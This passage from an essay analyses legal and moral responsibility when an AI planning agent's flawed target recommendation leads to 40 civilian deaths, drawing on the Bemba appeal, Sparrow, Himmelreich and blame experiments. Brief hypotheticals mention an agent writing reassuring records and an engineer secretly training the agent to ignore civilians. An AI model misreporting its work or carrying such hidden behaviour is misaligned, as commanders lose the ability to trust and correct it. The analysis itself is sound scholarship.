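| Limits on use | Redeploy violent soldiers and reduce opportunities for crime | Restrict the agent to certain areas, periods and kinds of target |
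| Postponement | Delay an operation | Hold the attack until somebody has checked the estimate |
| Response to a crime | Investigate, discipline and refer to the authorities | Investigate the people involved and withdraw the agent until engineers have repaired it |

The judges distinguished orders meant to prevent particular crimes from routine ones. A standing instruction to the agent to "comply with the law of war" is a routine order, and it would not have led anyone to discover the hospital. The order about utilities would have, because someone would have had to find out what the substation supplied.

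Testing also belongs on the list. Buchan and Tsagourias expect reasonable efforts to find and correct defects before use, and enough understanding for the commander to step in when something goes wrong. They do not expect a commander to check every line of code or predict everything the system will do.

Commanders also have duties after the attack. If the commander learned a week later that the staff officer had hidden the note, moving the officer to another post would not be enough. Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* distinguishes the duty to repress crimes, which includes stopping further ones, from the duty to submit them to authorities that can prosecute. It warns that armed forces sometimes charge people suspected of horrific violence with minor disciplinary offences. A commander who could not have known about the note before the attack could therefore still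 breach a duty by covering up for the officer.

### What is necessary and reasonable after Bemba

The law requires only "necessary and reasonable" measures, and the Bemba appeal is the leading decision on what that means. Bemba commanded his militia from across the border, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The trial judges described eight measures he had taken in response to reports of crimes, including a speech to the troops, letters to international officials, and an inquiry that led to the trial of seven soldiers for pillaging minor items and small sums. The judges considered these measures inadequate and listed six others he could have taken, from training the troops properly to dismissing offenders. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison, according to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*.

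The appeals judges at the International Criminal Court objected to this method. Commanders do not have to take every conceivable measure. They may consider the effect on their operations and choose the least disruptive measure if they can reasonably expect it to work. A court must also avoid hindsight. Setting the crimes beside a list of things the commander might have done proves little, so the court must identify a specific, available measure that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in comparable circumstances. The accused must also know the allegation in advance, but the trial judges had criticised Bemba for not redeploying troops to reduce their contact with civilians, a measure the charges never mentioned.

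At the river, the prosecutor could allege that the commander should have had somebody call the engineer to ask what the substation supplied before approving option C. A charge that the commander should have "supervised the agent better" would be too vague. Calling the engineer would have taken minutes and disrupted nothing, and with the test report on file, the commander would struggle to explain why a diligent officer would not have done it. The judgment also helps a commander after a first failure. If a ban on electricity and water targets would reasonably prevent another failure, the brigade could keep using the agent for ambushes.

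The judges also considered flawed inquiries. After the deaths at the clinic, the commander might have asked the company that built the agent to repair it, and the company might have wrongly reported that it had done so. By analogy with the judges' reasoning, the company's failure would count against the commander only if the shortcomings were serious and correctable, and the commander knew about them and had the authority to have them corrected. The commander would probably have a defence if they had no reason to doubt the repair, but would not if their own staff had warned that the fault was still there.

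Two judges dissented from the decision. ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) lists their opinion at 269 pages and the judgment at 80. Opinio Juris' *Bemba Acquittal Rests on Erroneous Application of Appellate Review Standard* (2018) objects that the majority gave no case for departing from the usual standard of appellate review, and argues that the new approach would make convictions nearly impossible. Amnesty International accepts the criticism of hypothetical lists but notes that neither set of judges clearly decided whether Bemba had failed to *prevent* crimes, for instance by not training his troops.

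The majority's most disputed point was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's difficulties as a "remote commander". Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* argues that the majority barely mentioned the trial judges' findings on how well he controlled his troops from a distance. It quotes the lawyer Miles Jackson, who would ask how a commander's location affects whether each measure was reasonable.

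Jackson's approach is better, especially for AI. Any commander could claim to be remote from a planning agent because nobody at headquarters can see how it reaches its conclusions. That would be a good reason for not correcting the model's internal settings, but not for failing to telephone an engineer or reject a target.

The prosecutor still has to link the failure to the crime. Amnesty International reports that the pre-trial judges required only that the commander's omission increased the risk of the crimes. The trial judges endorsed this test, but the appeals judges were divided on causation. The missing call would probably meet the test whether software or a dishonest officer had left out the hospital, because the commander would have learned about it if the engineer had answered.

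### A commander who does not understand the agent

A commander might truthfully tell a court that they did not understand how the AI planning agent worked. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a defence or an admission of fault.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders cannot rely on a lack of technical expertise. They treat that claim as an admission, because "should have known" requires commanders to learn what their weapons can and cannot do. In their view, commanders must also question the information a system gives them, since otherwise the system effectively replaces the commander. Boothby describes a similar position in the Lieber Institute essay, that a commander who does not understand a weapon should refuse to use it.

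Boothby also gives the opposing argument. In an urgent situation, refusing a system that seems to work well could be difficult or even negligent. If nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions, and only the system is fast enough, it may be wrong to place all the responsibility on the person who used it. Akkuş considers it unrealistic to expect commanders to understand the technology deeply. Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, go further and call the "should have known" standard impossible to meet for AI-enabled systems. They would ask whether the commander acted reasonably given the training the armed forces provided, and would place more responsibility on the officials who approved the system.

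Whether ignorance excuses a commander depends on what the commander failed to understand. Few officers could explain how a radio encrypts a message, and no court would expect a brigade commander to explain why a neural network produced a particular plan. But a commander can understand that the agent counts only the people near a target and does not account for who uses the electricity. That limitation can be explained in one sentence, and knowing it would have been enough to make a careful person ask about the substation. Jenks and Roff's claim is more convincing for a weapon that reacts in milliseconds than for a planner whose proposals wait until somebody approves them.

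The commander's position would be much stronger if nobody in the army had written that sentence. A brigade might receive a new model on Monday, with no training or test results, and meet the enemy on Wednesday. The court would ask what a reasonable commander in that position should have known about the model, and the answer might be very little. But the commander would still know that the model was new and that nobody in the brigade had tried it. Soldiers might die if the commander refused to use it at all. The commander could instead use it to plan the ambush and the attack on the bridge, and leave the substation alone until somebody had spoken to the engineer.

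## Whether the commander deserves moral blame

If a court acquits the brigade commander, it decides only that the prosecutor did not prove a crime. The families of the 40 dead may still believe that the commander did something seriously wrong. Blaming someone morally means judging that they acted badly and that resentment, or a demand for an apology, is a fair response. Unlike command responsibility, moral blame does not require a guilty subordinate.

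Moral blame does not always match legal guilt. A commander who approves option C without asking any questions commits no crime if the substation happens to supply only the enemy, but has still been careless with people's lives. An officer whom the army promoted too early might fail the legal test of what a reasonable commander should have known, yet deserve little blame because they did their best.

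Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with autonomous weapons. With planning agents, the problem is milder when a commander approves the plans, and nearly the same when the agent acts while the commander is out of contact.

### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

In the standard example, from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI makes no targeting error. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but none that could justify the attack. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument has five steps:

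1. A war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A system that learns can also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
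3. The commander is not responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, but a machine that chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun. Orders influence what it does without determining it, so blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.
4. The machine is not responsible. Only someone we can punish can deserve blame, and punishment has to cause suffering that other people would take seriously.
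5. Nobody is responsible, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first step by arguing that we owe the enemy a minimum of respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents, and objects only to ways of fighting that typically leave nobody responsible.

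Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control but do not understand enough to deserve punishment. He expects the weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. The comparison does not clearly support his argument, because few people would excuse a warlord on the grounds that the children he sent into battle made their own decisions, and most would blame him more for having sent children.

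### When the commander approves the plan

Sparrow accepts that the problem does not arise, at least for a while, if a person approves every decision to use lethal force. But he thinks a version of it remains when that person depends on an AI for the facts. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar and other data into icons marked as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. The river commander is in a similar position but has much more time.

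Sparrow's third step fails for a plan that a commander approves. Under the demanding definition of control in Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. At the river, the brigade destroys the substation if the commander approves option C and leaves it alone otherwise. The commander therefore controls the attack as fully as if a captain had designed it.

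The commander lacks knowledge, which philosophers usually treat as a separate condition for blame. Ignorance excuses people only if it is not their own fault, so it does not excuse a commander who had time to call the engineer and did not bother. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire based on an unverified report. The comparison is good, but armies have had far longer to teach officers when to doubt a scout than when to doubt an AI agent.

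The second step is also weaker for a planner. An agent that counts only the people near a target has a predictable fault, which its engineers could have found and disclosed. If they knew about it and told nobody, they deserve blame even on Sparrow's own account, since he makes an exception for negligence. The fourth step still holds, though its point about suffering may be unnecessary, because software that is not a moral agent does not deserve blame whether or not it can suffer.

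### When the commander is out of contact

Suppose instead that the commander gives the agent the intent, authorises it to choose an option and send tasks to armed drones, and then loses radio contact for the night. The agent chooses option C, and the commander learns of it in the morning. Sparrow's third step is much stronger here, because even by Himmelreich's definition the commander did not control the attack on this particular substation. With slightly different data, the agent would have chosen the bridge.

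Himmelreich replies that the commander still controlled a more general "probabilistic outcome", namely whether to send out a system that might attack some target or none. In one of his examples, a killer switches on a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer does not control which of them dies but is plainly responsible. Since the killer wants a death and the commander does not, Himmelreich adds a second example. The head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die. The head of the service hoped everyone would survive but still has to answer for taking the risk, which means explaining the decision and perhaps apologising. Himmelreich separates this *answerability* from blame, which depends on whether the decision was negligent or reckless.

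This reply achieves less than it seems to, because an outcome broad enough to cover an attack on any possible target, or on none, follows from any deployment. A commander who controls that outcome controls little more than the decision to deploy. This answers Sparrow if the commander is blamed for that decision, but it does not make the commander responsible for these 40 deaths as such, and Himmelreich does not claim that it does. He also leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took.

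The limits a commander could have set while the radio still worked matter more to blame than whether the commander expected mistakes in general. Himmelreich thinks commanders can easily foresee that an autonomous system will sometimes attack the wrong target, but such a general expectation is a weak basis for blame, just as it is a weak basis for finding that the commander had legal notice.

Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* describes how the US Navy set such limits on Captor, a mine from the late 1970s that released a homing torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. The navy could not supervise each mine, but it managed the danger to civilian ships by choosing where and when to lay them. Schieman points out that soldiers who lose contact can work out what to do from the commander's intent, but that it would be inappropriate to trust a system like Captor to do the same.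 By this standard, the river commander should have forbidden attacks on utilities for the night. Failing to do so was the commander's own fault, and the agent's later choice does not excuse it.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) describes cases in which everyone does what they can to foresee failures and the system still makes an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack. Suppose the commander had forbidden attacks on utilities, but the agent destroyed a bridge that carried the hospital's only power cable, and no map showed the cable. Under Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A captain who could not have known about the cable would be blameless too, so this is an accident rather than a responsibility gap.

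There would be a gap in responsibility if the agent could not see the cable and the sign on it, a captain at the bridge would have seen them, and the commander had no reason to expect this. Nobody would be to blame for the agent's attack, although a captain who went ahead with the same attack would have been. Such cases are possible but probably not typical of planning agents that an army has tested and restricted. If they are not typical, they would not make it wrong to use planning agents, even by Sparrow's standard.

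### Blame along the chain of command

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine separately. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the problem has to be solved within the military hierarchy, which distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits each one's autonomy. If autonomous weapons operate within that hierarchy, their creators and their civilian and military superiors share responsibility for what the weapons do.

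In the river case, these people might include the officials who put a new model into service without testing it, the general who told the brigade to use it, the staff officer who uploaded an incomplete map and the commander who did not call the engineer. Considering all of them is more realistic than looking for one culprit. Sharing blame does not have to reduce it for each person, since two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame. But if everyone involved had acted reasonably on what they knew, none of them would be to blame, so Schulzke's approach cannot close every responsibility gap.

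It also assumes that the hierarchy distributes blame fairly. *A Moral Bind?* argues that philosophers pay too little attention to how real armed forces assign responsibility and to the incentives that commanders face. Filler has a related worry about what he calls "moral car washing", in which senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control, and the blame falls on the people below them. In the river case, the staff officer with the map could easily be the one blamed.

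Filler nevertheless denies that AI changes the moral structure of responsibility. Rifles and cruise missiles never had intentions either, and the intention always came from the people who authorised force. As in army doctrine, commanders cannot delegate their responsibility. When a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility lies with those who designed it, set its limits and authorised its use. Filler concludes that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and is not inherent in the technology.

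Filler's main illustration is a navy captain who loses her command because her ship had a negligent collision while she was asleep in her cabin. This shows that navies hold captains answerable for their ships, but not that she deserves moral blame. He says leaders lose their posts for failing to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. That would be a moral failing, but someone would have to show that this captain was guilty of it. The comparison with rifles also suits an approved plan better than an agent that picks targets overnight. Still, Filler is probably right about most real cases, because an army that fields an untested planner has chosen to do so.

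A commander can also be to blame for refusing to use AI. Filler argues that a commander accepts avoidable harm for the sake of "moral safety" by choosing a familiar human process when a well-constrained AI option would probably kill fewer civilians. A commander who ignored the agent and ordered the ambush would have to explain the brigade's 18 expected casualties to their families.

### The risk taken and the number of dead

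Two hypothetical commanders each approve an attack on a town's substation, on the same evidence and without asking what the substation supplies. In the first town, the hospital depends on it, and 40 people die. In the second, the hospital has its own power plant, and one person dies. Most people would blame the first commander far more. But if people deserve blame only for what they control, both commanders deserve the same amount, because they made the same decision.

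Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Those who accept moral luck think a person can deserve more blame because of results beyond their control. Himmelreich notes that this view would also undermine Sparrow's argument, because a lack of control would no longer excuse the commander. Those who reject moral luck would blame both commanders for the risk they took.

It is possible to put rough numbers on that risk. Let *q* be the chance that the substation has a connection missing from the data that would raise the deaths from 1 to 40. The expected number of deaths is then

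1 + 39*q*

The bridge, with four expected deaths, is the safer target for civilians once *q* exceeds 3/39, or about 8%. A commander who reasonably put *q* at 1% would expect about 1.4 deaths at the substation and could think it the more humane choice. A commander who had read that the agent missed indirect deaths in 12 of 40 similar test problems might put *q* at 30% and expect 12.7 deaths there. If both chose the substation and the same 40 people died, the second commander would still have taken a much worse risk.

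Blame also depends on how much effort it would take to avoid the risk. Accepting even a 1% chance of 39 more deaths is hard to defend when a phone call could rule it out.

On this view, the commander is to blame for carelessness, which is less serious than deliberate killing even when 40 people die. The families may find that inadequate. But the number of dead can still affect what the commander owes them, such as a full explanation, an apology and help with an inquiry. Relatives would learn from the inquiry who took the decision and why, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know.

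### The share a soldier would have carried

A sergeant who knowingly destroys the hospital's power supply bears much of the blame. Schieman calls the blame for the killing itself "the soldier's share". If drones do the same job on an AI agent's instructions, this share either passes to somebody else or disappears.

One can argue that the blame a human subordinate would have deserved disappears when the subordinate is software, because blame is not a fixed quantity that somebody must always bear. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the blame a human would have deserved is a poor standard for how much is appropriate when no human did the act (reported in Oimann and Salatino, 2025, *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*). A commander who took the same care in either case should not be more blameworthy because the subordinate was software.

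Schieman argues that our existing understanding of command is enough to identify responsible people. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier who, during a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds that Green's leaders were to blame for leaving him in a position to commit these crimes, and that they would have been negligent even if he had killed nobody.

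This example counts against a simple transfer of blame. If Green's own blame does not reduce the leaders' blame, a machine's lack of blame should not by itself increase it. But Schieman also argues that sophisticated weapons impose heavier duties of foresight and competence, which supports blaming the commander more. When drones replace the sergeant, the duty to ask what the substation supplies passes to the commander and the staff. If they neglect it, they deserve extra blame for that neglect, but not for deliberate killing, since nobody killed these people deliberately.

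Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness" to the objection that this is unfair to commanders. That reply is inadequate because an army may have good reasons to make commanders answer for things they could not prevent, but those reasons do not make the commanders deserve blame. The "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose has the same problem. Under their proposal, a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for what autonomous robots do, even without any other causal link to it. The families would have someone to confront, but agreeing to accept responsibility for a robot's actions does not make a person morally to blame for them.

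If the soldier's share of the blame disappeared, an army could reduce the blame for its wars by replacing soldiers with software. That incentive is a strong reason to supervise agents closely and to record who authorised them, but it does not show that a particular commander deserves more blame.

### What experiments show about blame

Sparrow writes that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of his example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Each participant was randomly assigned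 to read that the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI able to make its own decisions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the general sent a human pilot or an AI. According to Oimann and Salatino, they were also quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible. Japanese participants held the general equally responsible in both versions, while Germans and Americans held the general more responsible for sending the AI. Even so, the general who sent the AI was rated less responsible than the human pilot. Oimann and Salatino take this as a sign that part of the pilot's responsibility had not passed to the commander.

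That inference is shaky because participants rated each character on a separate scale and could have given everyone a 7, so the ratings are not shares of a fixed total. Also, the general in the story did not approve the bombing, so the study provides little evidence about a commander who read and accepted a plan.

Other experiments examine how responsible commanders feel. In a 2018 study by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who delivered painful electric shocks on the commander's orders, and a victim. The researchers measured sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, by asking volunteers to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to judge this interval shorter when they feel they caused the result. By this measure, commanders felt less agency when somebody else delivered the shock than when they did it themselves,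 and agents felt less when following orders.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants could earn a little money by ordering a real, mildly painful shock. Some chose freely whether to give the order, while others passed on the experimenter's orders. Those who chose freely sometimes gave their orders to a person and sometimes to a robot that did not look human. Oimann and Salatino, citing a 2021 paper by Caspar and colleagues, report that commanders rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot. But brain activity linked to empathy was lower in people who freely gave orders than in people who freely delivered the shocks themselves.

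These results suggest that giving orders to either a person or a machine can weaken a commander's feeling of responsibility, and that using a machine does not necessarily weaken it more. It is uncertain how far they apply to a brigade, because the shocks were mild and immediate, whereas a brigade commander's decision may kill people hours later in a town the commander cannot see.

Oimann and Salatino sensibly conclude that the findings give reasons for caution in extending command responsibility to AI but do not rule it out, because what people feel does not settle what they deserve. The dispute over General Yamashita's conviction, for example, was not about how he felt. The commander at the river may likewise deserve a great deal of blame while feeling no guilt, or deserve none while feeling terrible. A stranger's willingness to blame EMEX2 also does not mean that the software understands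 what it did.

Findings like these can still weaken an argument that relies on a supposedly shared intuition, as Sparrow's argument about machines partly does. They can also help predict what people will do after an attack. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* discusses John Danaher's warning that when a robot causes harm, people may want retribution but have no suitable target for it. Kneer and Christen point out that people might then blame someone who took every precaution, or blame the machine and let a guilty person escape. Manufacturers and users could encourage people to blame the machine. If the town at the river accepted that "the AI did it", people there might never ask why the commander didn't call the engineer.

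## Other ways to assign responsibility, in force and proposed

Command responsibility requires a guilty subordinate, and there may not be one at the river. A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with the unlawful attack. If that fails, the army can discipline the commander and the state can compensate the families. Lawyers have proposed new rules for the remaining cases, and governments spent much of 2026 arguing about other proposals.

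### Charging the commander with the attack itself

Article 25 of the Rome Statute lists the ways in which a person can be guilty of a crime before the International Criminal Court. Three of them could apply to someone who approved option C:

- *Ordering the crime.* A person in authority tells somebody else to commit it. This fits a commander who sends a demolition crew to the substation, but not an instruction to the planning agent, which cannot commit a crime.
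- *Committing the crime through another person.* The culprit uses someone else as an instrument, typically a child, a person acting under threat or a person the culprit has deceived.
- *Committing the crime as an individual.* The culprit carries it out personally, with whatever tools are available.

Spadaro distinguishes committing a crime through another person from superior responsibility, and cites the court's 2008 decision on the charges against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The judges also applied the idea of committing a crime through another person to leaders who control an organisation so tightly that its members carry out orders almost automatically.

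A planning agent is a machine, not "another person" under Article 25, because the court can try only human beings. The article also says it makes no difference whether the other person is criminally responsible, which would be odd to add if "person" included software, since software never can be. The prosecutor can still charge the person who used the agent, because someone who commits a crime with a tool commits it as an individual, and for this purpose a planning agent that sends drones to a substation is a tool just as a rifle is.

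This closes a loophole. Suppose the commander knew about the hospital, wanted the 20 hours of delay anyway, and deleted the hospital from the agent's data so that the agent would recommend the substation. The commander could not escape responsibility by pointing to the recommendation. Similarly, the staff officer who hid the engineer's note arguably committed the crime through the commander, who outranked the officer but had been deceived. Neither case requires deciding whether software can be a subordinate.

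### What the commander must have had in mind

Charging the commander directly removes the need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, but the prosecutor then has to prove the commander's own guilty mind. Under the general rule in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, an accused who did not mean to cause the result must have been nearly certain it would happen.

Where the Statute has special wording for a crime, as it does for disproportionate attacks, that wording overrides Article 30. The accused must have known that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm. A footnote in the Elements of Crimes, a document that helps the court interpret the Statute, also requires the accused to have personally judged the harm clearly excessive. A commander who knew that 40 people would die might therefore claim to have thought the delay worth those deaths, though the judges could test that claim against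 what the commander knew. In one respect the crime is easier to prove than murder, because it is complete when the attack begins, even if nobody dies.

Even if approving option C without checking was careless, the commander expected one death and so lacked that knowledge. The estimate that put the substation first in the ranking is also the defence's best evidence.

Additional Protocol I can be read as setting a lower bar, but mainly for attacks on civilians. Article 85 requires that the most serious breaches be "wilful", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 1987 commentary, interprets that word to include recklessness. The judges in *Galić* adopted this reading for attacks on civilians. For disproportionate attacks, Article 85 also requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive harm. Recklessness is therefore most useful against a commander who shells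 a building without caring whether it is a barracks or a block of flats, and less useful at the river, where the substation was a military objective.

It is harder to classify a commander who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided learning it, for example by ending the call when the engineer started to explain what the substation supplied. American courts treat such wilful blindness as knowledge if the accused believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. It is less clear that the International Criminal Court would.

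A real case shows how hard it is to bring direct charges. In September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River in Afghanistan. The German colonel Georg Klein asked American aircraft to bomb them. An informant had said that only insurgents were there, and Klein's staff confirmed this several times, but always with the same informant. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them villagers collecting fuel. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because Klein had believed that no civilians were present. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation adequate.

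Klein did have someone ask. The table applies the standards to four versions of the river commander. A state could make recklessness enough for this crime, and the recklessness column assumes that it has.

| When approving option C, the commander... | Rome Statute | Recklessness enough | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| knew that about 40 people would die and that this was excessive | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
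| thought there was a 30% chance of this and went ahead | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| never thought about it, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| asked the engineer and got a wrong answer | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

### Military discipline

Dereliction of duty, in the last column, is an offence under military law. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit it if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully or through neglect. The duty can come from a treaty, regulation, order, standard operating procedure or custom. Neglect that leads to a death is punishable by up to 18 months in prison.

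If the brigade had a standing order that a named officer must find out what a utility supplies before anyone attacks it, a failure to do so would be fairly simple to prosecute. Without such an order, the prosecutor would have to argue from the general duty to take precautions, which the defence could contest much more easily. An army that wants to hold people accountable for how they use planning agents should therefore write the checks down as duties.

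Dereliction of duty does not cover ineptitude, so someone who honestly tries to do a job but is not capable of it is not guilty. A commander who had just received a new model, with no training in how to use it, might rely on this. The fault would then lie more with whoever sent the model, but it may be hard to find one official whose duty was to provide the training.

Discipline also depends on the army's willingness to act against its own officers, and the relatives of the dead have no say in it. The 16 people disciplined over the strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital received administrative penalties, and nobody stood trial. Military discipline does not normally reach civilians, although their employers can act. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers using outdated maps had mistaken the building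 for a Yugoslav arms agency. The Central Intelligence Agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

### Developers

An engineer who built the agent is even harder to hold criminally responsible. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and the engineer may have finished work before the conflict began. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is guilty only if they acted for the purpose of making it easier to commit. An engineer who forgot about indirect deaths had no such purpose, but one who secretly trained the agent to ignore civilians might well be guilty. In that case, as Spadaro notes of people who develop weapons, the engineer's superiors could bear superior responsibility in the ordinary way, because the engineer is a human subordinate.

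A company may be easier to prosecute than its staff, but only in some countries. American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee committed within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit, though this still requires a guilty employee. German criminal law is based on personal blame and does not allow the prosecution of companies.

The families could also sue for damages, though American law gives military suppliers strong protection. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, suppliers have generally had a defence against claims over design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any danger that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a company a reason to tell the army that its agent counts only the people near a target.

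Claims that arise from combat face a further obstacle, because a federal appeals court held in 1992 that American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime. The case arose after the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The court rejected claims by relatives, who had sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system, alleging that the system's design was defective.

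### The state

State responsibility does not require an individual culprit. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and a similar rule in the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. If the commander failed to take a feasible precaution, the state owes compensation even though nobody committed a crime. The state is responsible whether the fault lay with the commander, the staff officer or the general who issued the agent, because it acts through all of them.

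But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule. If the commander called the engineer and got a wrong answer, the brigade probably took all feasible precautions, in which case the state would owe nothing for the 40 deaths.

Families also struggle to collect compensation even when a state has broken the law. International claims usually belong to governments. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 over an invasion, and the court awarded Congo $325 million in 2022. Relatives of people killed at the Kunduz River sued Germany in German courts and lost.

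Governments sometimes pay without admitting liability. Germany paid $5,000 for each of about 100 people killed or injured at the Kunduz River. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, or about $249,000 each. The American payment was about fifty times as large per person, most likely because Iran had a case pending at the International Court of Justice.

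### Extending command responsibility to machines

Some lawyers think existing law is nearly enough. Spadaro cites Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that critics of autonomous weapons overstate the accountability gap. Others would extend the law to cover a commander who was careless but not criminal.

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed in 2017 to adapt command responsibility itself by holding commanders to a standard for autonomous weapons that he calls "dynamic diligence". Experts on the weapon system would keep adjusting how people and the system work together, repeatedly test its compliance with IHL, even after deployment, and change the limits on when, where and for how long it operates. A commander who neglected this would be responsible for the system's unlawful attacks in much the same way as for a soldier's.

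These duties are sensible, and a brigade could apply most of them to a planning agent. The objection is to the conviction that follows, because nobody should be punished without fault. Spadaro quotes the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it unjust to punish commanders for a weapon's actions that they "can neither predict nor punish". Spadaro also cites German law, under which people can be blamed only if they could have avoided the wrong. Operators who had no chance to intervene, or whose system was impossible to understand, therefore could not be blamed. Convicting them anyway would also damage the moral standing of international criminal law.

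The objection is strong for a weapon that acts in milliseconds but weaker for a planner, because the river commander could have rejected option C. It also does not fully answer Margulies, because a commander who ignored the duties of diligence is at fault. The remaining problem is that the verdict could mislabel the wrong. A court would record that the commander was responsible for a disproportionate attack, even though no person knew it was disproportionate and no machine had identified it as such. If the wrong was failing to test the agent, the charge should be for that failure.

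### Wider command accountability

James Kraska of the US Naval War College offers a broader idea, command accountability. As Spadaro describes it, the term reflects the culture of armed forces and how they work, and covers administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. An army could remove the river commander from the post, block a promotion or issue a reprimand, and reserve prosecution for commanders who had a guilty mind.

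This is closer to what armies already do, and it partly avoids the objection about fault. Losing a command is not a criminal punishment, and a general may reasonably replace a brigade commander who has lost the confidence of the troops, even if the commander did nothing wrong. But the objection still applies when the measure is meant as a penalty. Commanders who expected to lose their careers over a defect that no test could have revealed might refuse to use an agent that would save lives.

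Kraska's approach also leaves the decision with the army, so it has the same weaknesses as military discipline. The staff officer's superiors may have ordered the brigade to use the agent themselves, which would give them a strong incentive to decide that a reprimand for the officer is enough.

### An offence of negligence

A legislature could instead create an offence of approving an attack without taking feasible precautions, where this leads to civilian deaths. Canada and Germany already have similar offences. Canada's covers military commanders who fail to control their subordinates, including those who were criminally negligent in not knowing about a crime. In Germany, a commander who negligently fails to supervise a subordinate can go to prison for up to three years if the subordinate's crime was foreseeable and preventable. Both laws separate the commander's neglect from the war crime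 itself, so the conviction describes more accurately what the commander did wrong. But both still require a crime by a subordinate, and the new offence would have to drop that condition to be useful in the river case.

Here, too, the main objection is about fault. Some philosophers of law argue that people who never noticed a risk do not deserve punishment, because they did not choose to do wrong. This would be a good reason not to call such a commander a war criminal, but most legal systems do punish drivers and surgeons whose gross carelessness kills someone.

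Soldiers have a better version of the objection, because they work under fire with poor information, and a court sitting years later may see a risk that nobody could have seen then. The offence should therefore cover only gross departures from what a reasonable commander would do, and the court should compare the risk with the effort of avoiding it. Even at a 1% chance of a hidden connection like the hospital's, a call that let the brigade switch to the bridge would save, on average,

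0.01 × (40 − 4) = 0.36 lives

That is a lot to weigh against a ten-minute phone call. But if the delay would have exposed the brigade to a serious attack, the commander might have been right not to wait.

The offence could also lead officers who fear prosecution to keep fewer records, or to let the agent write reassuring ones. Staff officers might hesitate to report near misses, which are some of the most useful information an army can have about its software. Aviation safety investigators face the same difficulty, and many countries limit how courts can use pilots' statements to investigators.

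### War torts

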